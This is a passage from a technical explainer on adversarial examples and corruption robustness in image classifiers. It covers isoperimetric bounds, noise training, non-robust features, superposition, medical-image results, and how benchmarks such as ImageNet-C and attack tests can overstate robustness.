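The measurements cover a handful of networks. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers every possible classifier, but it concerns a different set of images. The original version of this theorem is about area: among all plots of land with the same area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. The Gaussian version uses probability in place of area. Take a set of errors E that contains a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, and widen it by a distance ε in every direction. Among all sets with the same μ, a half-space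 gains the least probability. For any set of errors, then, a random noisy copy x satisfies

P[d(x, E) ≤ ε] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

The right-hand side equals one half when ε = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as in the half-space formula. So at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 95% lie within 0.40.

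The theorem doesn't limit how far a clean image can be from the nearest error. A classifier could be right about every image within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong about every image further away. With noise of σ = 0.1, it would misclassify about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the photograph and so only 0.17 from an error, which is consistent with the theorem. But the photograph itself is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times the distance the half-space formula would predict. Ford and colleagues therefore have to rely on their measurements to show that clean images are close to errors.

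They also measured how close real networks come to the theorem's limit. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, ran 200 steps of PGD on each and recorded the median distance to an error. All five networks were close to the limit. A better boundary shape can therefore move errors only a little further from noisy images, and the main way to move them further is to make fewer mistakes on those images. The network trained to withstand PGD fits this, because most of its gain on noisy images came from a lower error rate in noise.

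Other theorems do deal with clean images, but they need assumptions about how those images are distributed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a result by Shafahi and colleagues, in which an image is either misclassified already or has an error within ε with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density that the images of a class reach anywhere in image space. If the images were spread evenly over the whole space, U would be 1, and more than 99% of them would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an error. Real images are far from evenly spread. If each of a photograph's 150,528 values stays within 98.5% of its range, that alone raises U to about 10⁹⁸⁸. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 27, which is equivalent to changing every value by 18 brightness steps. The theorem is correct,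 but with such a high U it can't explain errors caused by invisible perturbations.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies related inequalities to networks with random weights. Like Daniely and Mehalel's proof, it covers untrained networks.

### Training on noisy images

If the two kinds of error are linked, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise of varying strength, up to σ = 0.4. They then tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 artificial corruptions. They applied the corruptions in memory, where software problems ruled out three, and they excluded Gaussian noise from the average. Average accuracy on the remaining 11 rose from 45.0% to 52.6%.

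| Corruption, applied in memory | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| Elastic distortion | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
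| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Much of the gain comes from the two types of noise. Without them, the average rises only from 46.4% to 49.4%. Accuracy falls in fog and at low contrast, and the losses grow with severity. In the heaviest fog, it drops from 51.0% to 39.6%.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-10. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the network trained to withstand PGD was 55.3% accurate, and networks trained with Gaussian noise were below 20%. Training with the heavier noise (up to σ = 0.4) gave an average accuracy of 74.7% over all the corruptions, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.3%. The losses may occur because a network that learns to ignore faint variation also ignores faint objects, but Ford and colleagues leave the cause open. Fog matters at least as much as noise for a self-driving car, so a network with a better average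 score could still make the car perform worse.

Each training method also helped with the problem it wasn't designed for. On CIFAR-10 images with shot noise, the network trained to withstand PGD was 82.8% accurate, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary network. Training with Gaussian noise improved resistance to PGD, though less than training on PGD images did.

A network trained on noisy images still makes errors on new images with the same level of noise. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15, a network reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. The network had nearly memorised the noisy training set but did not generalise well to new noisy images. The errors were also spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand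 under that noise. For these images, the half-space formula gives a distance to the nearest error of 0.31 or less.

The improvement can also depend on details that are hard to see. At the strongest Gaussian noise setting, the noise-trained Inception v3 was 57% accurate when the researchers added the noise in memory, but 10% accurate on the published version of the same benchmark, which stores the noisy pictures as JPEG files. The model labeled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence in the first version and "submarine" with 52% confidence in the JPEG version, although a person would find the two hard to tell apart.

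Averaged over all five strengths of Gaussian noise, JPEG compression lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by 27 points (from 67.5% to 40.3%) and the ordinary network's by less than 4 (from 40.3% to 36.6%). The noise-trained network had apparently learned to cope with a very specific kind of noise, which compression altered.

### Noise as a test for defences

An attack can fail because a defence works, or because the defence hides the gradient that the attack needs. Adding random noise doesn't require a gradient, so Ford and colleagues suggest using it to check defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels, denoising, and random resizing and padding. Stronger attacks had already defeated all of them. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this test could have cast doubt on them before anyone designed those attacks.

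But a defence can fail the check and still withstand small perturbations. The exception is a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It resists small L-infinity perturbations, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. With randomly chosen pixels turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network.

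The digits are mostly pure black and pure white, and the network seems to have learned to round each pixel to one or the other. Rounding at 0.5 removes every change smaller than half the brightness range, but Gaussian noise can exceed that limit. With σ = 0.3, it pushes about 5% of black or white pixels past the midpoint, and rounding turns each into a full-strength error. The half-space picture doesn't apply, because rounding makes the network far from linear. Rounding would help little with X-rays or street scenes, where most of the information is in the greys.

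Passing the check isn't proof of safety either. Noise training greatly improves accuracy in noise, but it leaves many images open to attack.

### Errors off the data manifold

Noise training may fall short partly because of a lack of data. Kindermans and Staats (2022) tested this in *When adversarial examples are excusable* with pictures they could generate in unlimited numbers. Each was a 60 by 60 pixel drawing of a curve, and the network had to decide whether the curve crossed itself. A program drew each curve from a list of parameters and computed the correct answer. The possible drawings form the data manifold, the set of images that the data source can produce.

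They trained a network on 66 million drawings, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set, without repeating any. It was 98.75% accurate on new drawings. A PGD attack on the pixels with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut this to 12.86%. They then let the attack change only the curve's parameters, so that every altered image was still a proper drawing, and recomputed the correct answer each time. The most effective attack of this kind left accuracy at 94.8%. It succeeded mostly on drawings that people would also find ambiguous, while the pixel attack also succeeded on drawings with obvious crossings.

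Next, Kindermans and Staats widened the manifold by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the training images. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, eliminating about 92% of the errors. The half-space formula helps explain why the effect was so large. At σ = 0.08, an error at a distance of 0.15 from a drawing corresponds to an error rate of about 3% in noise. If the boundary is roughly flat, any drawing with a lower error rate should be safe from the attack. With 66 million examples, the network apparently got most drawings below 3%.

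This supports the link between the two kinds of error and shows that nearby errors aren't inevitable in a space of 3,600 dimensions. Kindermans and Staats don't expect the same success with photographs. Noise training worked less well on larger drawings, with 88.52% accuracy under attack at 120 by 120 pixels and the same change per pixel. Photographs also have uncertain labels, and nobody has a program that generates every possible street scene or chest X-ray. A hospital's situation, with a few thousand labelled scans, is much closer to that of Ford's CIFAR-10 network (77.5%) than to that of the network trained on drawings.

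### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample them, they start from random pixels and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. Most of the resulting images still look like noise.

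Salvatore and colleagues then use the participation ratio to estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. This ratio is the square of the summed variances along the samples' main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally in every direction, and 1 if it varies in only one. The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary network's samples and about 10 for real photographs of one class. They propose that each class comes close to every image because it extends in nearly every direction.

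Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, and random images were further from those classes. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 250. Samples were recognisable as animals only in a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, including a deer class with a ratio of 80.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measurements are not independent. Every sample begins as random pixels, which already vary in all 3,072 directions. If a class lies very close to the starting point, the search stops almost immediately and the sample keeps nearly all of that variation, so a short distance automatically produces a high dimension.

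Salvatore and colleagues also suggest that such a class fills nearly all of image space, but ten separate classes can't all do that at once. The isoperimetric inequality shows that a class can be close to most noisy copies of an image without filling the space, since a set that contains only 1% of the copies can still lie within 0.40 of at least 95% of them.

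## What the classifier has learned that makes it fragile

The half-space account predicts roughly how far away the errors are, but not which patterns in a picture the network relies on. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that some of these patterns are invisible to people. These invisible patterns predict the label well on ordinary pictures, so training favours them, but a tiny perturbation can reverse them.

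### Patterns that predict the label but reverse easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they write the two possible labels as y = +1 and y = −1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that its sign tends to match the label.
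- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed each picture, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.
- A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push that average below zero.

Ordinary training only lowers the loss on unaltered pictures, so it makes no distinction between robust and non-robust features.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes artificial data in which each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong value and many weak ones. The strong value equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each weak value is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. If that mean is 0.03 from zero, the sign of one weak value matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 weak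 values has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.06 barely affects the strong value, but can shift the average of the weak values from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of that average is then right only 0.13% of the time.

| Feature | Average of y·f(x), clean | Average of y·f(x), after the attack |
|---|---|---|
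| Strong value | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the weak values, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

As in the linear argument, thousands of small changes add up. But here the weak values carry real information, so a classifier that ignored them would make more mistakes on clean data.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only the non-robust features matched the labels:

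1. Train an ordinary network on a standard set of photographs, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training photograph, for instance "dog" for a photograph of a cat.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network give the target label.
4. Store the altered photograph under the target label. To a person, it is a photograph of a cat that somebody has labelled "dog" by mistake.
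5. Train a new network from scratch on these photographs alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they gave each photograph a random target. In the other, they chose targets by a fixed rule, so that every cat might become a "dog" and every dog a "horse".

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
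|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Because the targets were random, the visible object in a photograph is almost no help in predicting its label. Photographs labelled "dog" show animals and vehicles of every class, and what they share is a faint pattern that the first network associates with dogs. The new network, which learned from these photographs, still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%. This means that the pattern isn't specific to the first network, but also occurs in normal photographs and helps to identify them.

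Some of the new network's accuracy could come from a trace of visible dog that the perturbation adds to each picture. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounted for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule addresses this possibility more directly, because under it the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that relied on that content would label every normal cat "dog" and score far below 10%, yet the new network scored 43.7%.

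Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features used by a network that adversarial training had made robust. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. A network trained on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both clean and attacked photographs. When they rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network again had good accuracy on clean photographs but almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data lack non-robust features.

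The account also suggests that perturbations transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set. The designs that learned most from it were also misled most often by the first network's perturbations.

Several research groups published commentaries on this work in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the groups that were sceptical at first replicated and extended the findings. But the findings don't explain every attack. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these errors have a different cause.

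### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

If non-robust features are useful, a classifier that does not use them should have lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for their artificial data, where any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

High clean accuracy limits how well a classifier can resist the attack, because the attack makes the weak values look exactly like those of the other class. An attacked example whose strong value is right then looks the same as a clean example of the other class whose strong value is wrong. Such clean examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. But it resists the attack only when it gives the answer that is wrong for these clean examples. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the other 95% correctly under attack, which is 19%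 of the data. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong value gets 95% on both clean and attacked data. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

Whether this applies to photographs is disputed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. The objection seems fair, because after the shift nearly all the evidence favours the other class, so a well-informed observer would change the label too. The panda photograph is different because anyone can still see a panda in it.

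*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that image classification doesn't inherently require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Near-identical pictures from different classes are so rare that they don't appear in the test sets, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Ilyas and colleagues describe artificial data of this type, where a perfect classifier exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one. Such a classifier is hard to find in practice, and the training methods in use have usually made classifiers more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

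The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on how much training data there is. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when they trained on a small number of handwritten digits but lowered it when they used the full set. The benefit was weaker for photographs, so a hospital with few scans can't count on it.

### The same patterns in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. They used random targets and changed each pixel by at most 4/255. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that a common diagnosis doesn't dominate the score.

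Networks trained only on non-robust features scored well above chance on all five sets. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, they scored 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, they scored 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. An adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, scored 83.68% on the same X-rays. Patterns a radiologist can't see were therefore almost as useful for classifying these X-rays as robust features.

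Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. They also tested both on MedMNIST-C, which applies artificial corruptions such as blur and noise to the same test images.

| Balanced accuracy | PathMNIST | OctMNIST (retinal scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, ordinary training | 88.55% | 82.90% |
| Clean images, adversarial training | 76.08% | 72.60% |
| Corrupted images, ordinary training | 24.89% | 27.72% |
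| Corrupted images, adversarial training | 45.78% | 60.90% |
| AutoAttack at 4/255, ordinary training | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarial training | 57.45% | 59.00% |

OctMNIST has four classes, so the ordinary network's 27.72% accuracy on corrupted scans is barely better than guessing. Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in every set except PneumoniaMNIST. Doubling the budget to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern on clean images.

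These results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels and a single convolutional design. Whether a feature counts as robust depends partly on resolution. With the same limit on the change to each pixel, an attacker can combine more small changes in a larger image, so a feature that is robust at 32 pixels may not be robust in a full-size scan. The corruptions were artificial, and Mouton and colleagues didn't test images from another hospital. They also didn't train any network on corrupted images, though doing so might have closed part of the gap with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. The comparison doesn't establish that non-robust features caused the failures under corruption, because adversarial training changes other things about a network as well.

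### Texture, and what people can see

A network can also rely on visible patterns, such as texture, that people give less weight. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 labeled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three labels. People mostly relied on shape in such tests. The same network learned to use shape when it was trained on images with artificially altered textures.

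Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A network shown a picture with conflicting cues has to choose between them, but its choice doesn't necessarily show how much it depends on each. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much accuracy fell. Convolutional networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and newer designs and training methods reduced that dependence. Medical models relied more on colour.

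Neither result explains adversarial perturbations directly. The texture of elephant skin is easy to see and would still be recognizable after a change of 4/255 per pixel, so it is a robust feature. The patterns in the relabelling experiment are much fainter, and many attacks put them in the high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice them.

However, these perturbations can also influence people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. One copy had a perturbation that pushed networks towards "cat". In one experiment, the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its size but misaligned it with the picture. The perturbations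 ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and participants had unlimited time.

People chose the copy the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. The 95% confidence intervals for this bias were 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in two others, each with nearly 400 participants. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared in every class tested.

In a separate experiment, 38 people saw each picture only briefly and had to choose between its true class and the attacker's. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with flipped perturbations. That test changed brightness by up to 32 steps, which may have hidden useful parts of the picture, so the paired comparisons are better evidence.

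Earlier results conflicted. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often guess the label a machine had given, but many of its images had conspicuous changes, such as a patch in one corner. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using subtle changes and matched controls. Their result suggests that some non-robust features are real regularities in images that people are weakly sensitive to. But the same perturbations that completely change a network's answer shift people's choices by only a few percentage points, and only when the image's obvious content doesn't settle the question.

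### More features than dimensions

The non-robust-feature account describes patterns in the data but not how a network stores them, which is where a second account starts. A hidden layer with 512 numbers can represent 512 features along perpendicular directions, so changing one feature doesn't affect the others. Networks often need more features than that. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers, so it has to use overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

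Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. The layer stores the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ, and the network reads feature j by projecting that sum onto vⱼ:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The second term is the interference. It is zero if the directions are at right angles, and usually small if only a few features are active at once, as in most ordinary pictures.

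The problem appears even when a classifier represents just three classes in two dimensions. Suppose the classes have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the input lists the evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. An attacker wants the classifier to label a class 1 input as class 3.

| Class | Evidence before | Score before | Evidence after | Score after |
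|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Class 1 still has by far the most evidence after the attack, but the network now outputs class 3. The attacker mostly added evidence for class 2, which seems irrelevant but overlaps with class 3. The change has an L2 norm of 0.40. With three dimensions and no overlap between classes, the attacker would need a change of at least 0.71, and at that size class 3 would have as much evidence as class 1.

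Real networks have far more features, and the effects add up. If 400 features each overlap a target by 0.05, activating each by 0.02 adds 0.4 to the target's reading. This may be why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since the features involved needn't be related.

### Experiments on superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Such a model packs in more features when each is rarely active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models with different levels of feature activity. Vulnerability to attack generally rose with the number of features per hidden dimension, but dipped where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training on the same kind of model reduced superposition. So in the toy models,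 changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

In ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether more robust networks have less superposition. They could not test whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust, because nobody had a way to change superposition directly in a real network. They took existing versions of ResNet18 trained to withstand L2 attacks of different sizes and fitted each with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage, PGD images also activated about 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did (351 against 126), while FGSM images activated about the same number as clean images.

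This evidence is indirect, because a layer that represents fewer things is easier to reconstruct whether or not overlap caused the errors. The experiment shows an effect of adversarial training but does not establish how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

For small linear networks, Stevinson and colleagues derived an exact formula for the best L2 perturbation from the overlaps between the directions in which the network stores inputs and those from which it reads classes. To turn class j into class k, the perturbation changes each input i in proportion to vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ), where vᵢ is the direction for that input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the two classes. The formula closely matched the perturbations PGD found.

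Robustness also depended on the amount of compression. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change that flipped the network's answer also changed the correct answer. With five dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 87.2% for ten classes to 33.5% for twenty.

How often an attack on one network worked on another depended on which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When all the inputs followed one common pattern of correlation, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Correlations in photographs may constrain how networks store features in the same way, which could explain why networks trained on similar photographs share weaknesses.

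In image classifiers, how well the overlaps between classes predict an attack's effects depends heavily on compression. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrowed layer before the class scores. They measured how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the new label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version was 58.7% accurate on clean images. Strong weight decay, a common training setting that keeps the weights small, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 without a narrowed layer. So a network may compress its features without its designers intending it, but at ordinary settings the overlaps in the last layer explain little. Overlap in earlier layers could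 still matter.

### Where the two accounts meet

The accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, it depends on the pattern in the data and how much an attacker can change the image. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on how the network stores the feature, so the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another. If overlapping storage of features (superposition) is the main cause, a wider network with room for every feature should be much safer, but if the data are the main cause, it should be hardly any safer.

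The toy examples suggest that either cause alone can make a classifier fragile. A linear classifier trained on the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues is fragile even though it has no hidden layer and so no superposition. In the task of Stevinson and colleagues, a robust classifier is possible, and the errors appear only when the network has to compress. Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a classifier trained on photographs or scans.

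The relabelling experiment is compatible with both explanations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a perturbation contains small amounts of many useful features that interfere with one another, and that a new network can learn from these features. Their explanation still requires the features to occur in normal photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues found.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tries to join the accounts. It proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and made seventy features non-robust in advance by multiplying their values by 0.2, while multiplying the other thirty by 6. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly those seventy at all four levels of activity.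 The model with ordinary training had dropped none at two of these levels.

The set-up makes this exact match likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input size, or about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and the model lost very little by dropping it. The model also reconstructs its input instead of predicting labels, so its weak features are easy to disturb but not "useful" as Ilyas and colleagues defined the term. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up is an approximation and proposes using sparse autoencoders to test the idea in real networks. Such a test would have to identify the features that an image classifier loses during adversarial training, then check whether they predicted the label and whether a small perturbation could have reversed them.

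## How fragility is measured, and how measurements mislead

Researchers measure a classifier's fragility in two main ways. A corruption benchmark applies a fixed set of noise, blur and weather effects to test images and counts the errors. An attack test searches for the most damaging change to each image within a size limit, then counts the images still classified correctly. Both can make a network seem more robust than it is, for different reasons.

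### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, partly so that researchers couldn't pick the corruptions that happened to suit their method. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
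- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption in the benchmark has five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage absent from its training data.

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would mix easy and hard tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the reference:

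CE = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Here is the calculation for fog, with invented error rates:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
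| Newer network | 30% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 75% | 240 |

The newer network's corruption error is 240/350, or 68.6%. Part of that improvement comes from the newer network making fewer mistakes even on clear photographs. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error rate at every severity before dividing. With the real clean error rates of ResNet-50 (23.9%) and AlexNet (43.5%), it is (240 − 119.5) / (350 − 217.5), or 90.9%. Fog therefore adds almost as many errors to the newer network as to AlexNet.

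ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet, the baseline. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress since AlexNet on relative mCE, which measures how much a network's error rises when clean images are corrupted.

Because the mCE divides a network's error rates by AlexNet's, it gives more weight to progress on the corruptions AlexNet handled best. Suppose AlexNet gets 45% of images wrong under one corruption and 90% under another. Cutting a network's error rate by 9 percentage points then improves its score by 20 points on the first but only 10 on the second. The average can also hide losses, such as the drop in accuracy under fog that Ford and colleagues found after noise training. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also notes that researchers have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways. JPEG storage alone cut one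 network's accuracy from 57% to 10% in Ford's tests, so a small difference in mCE between two papers may not reflect a real difference in robustness.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests stability. The network labels a sequence of more than 30 frames in which a photograph slides, tilts or brightens slightly. The benchmark counts how often the label changes, so a network that gives every frame the same wrong label gets a perfect score.

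### Why web-trained models need a harder test

ImageNet-C measures how a network handles unfamiliar damage only if the network hasn't trained on similar damage. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet alone, but many newer models learn from huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found such pictures in one of these collections, LAION-400M (*LAION-C*, 2025). A high ImageNet-C score may therefore show only that the model has seen similar images.

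Their replacement uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third redraws it as bent vertical lines. The other three shift horizontal strips, add overlapping shapes, and brighten and darken alternate squares of a grid. The model has to choose among 16 broad classes, such as "dog" or "boat".

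One large vision transformer, trained on web images, was 99.8% accurate on undistorted photographs. It scored 88.2% on the checkerboard of light and dark squares, 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on stickers. After further training on these same distortions, it reached 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify many more of the objects than it had at first.

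Li and colleagues also tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory, over 11,400 trials. Each student saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The best of the 58 models matched or beat the best student on most tests, and was far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. People still beat every model on the most severe vertical lines. The results are a large change from Dodge and Karam's earlier study of dog breeds, where people did far better than networks on distorted photographs.

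However, the comparison is between the best model and the best person, and most models still did worse than people on mosaics and shifted strips. The models also had prior exposure to ImageNet's categories. People and models also made different mistakes. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4. A model that matches people on average can still fail on a picture that nobody would find difficult. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so current systems may score higher.

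### What an attack can prove

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under all noise within the budget. Testing with an attack gives only an upper bound on this share, because the errors it finds are real but it may miss others that a better attack would find.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those 900. Its robust accuracy is then at most 50%. If a second attack makes it misclassify 60 of the remaining 500, the limit drops to 44%. Testers therefore run several attacks and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

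A network's robustness score can depend entirely on the attack used to test it. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained networks. One training method shows the network 20 random perturbations of each image and concentrates on the most damaging. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 33.5% under 20 steps of PGD, but 0% under both Carlini and Wagner's attack and AutoAttack. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 49.5%, 49.2% and 46.3% under the three attacks respectively.

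### Gradient masking

PGD can fail because a defence has spoiled the gradient while leaving the errors in place. This is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner highlighted it in 2018 as a source of false claims, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts. *REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three forms:

- Vanishing gradients are too small to guide the attack. A very confident network can have such a flat loss that the computer rounds the slopes to zero.
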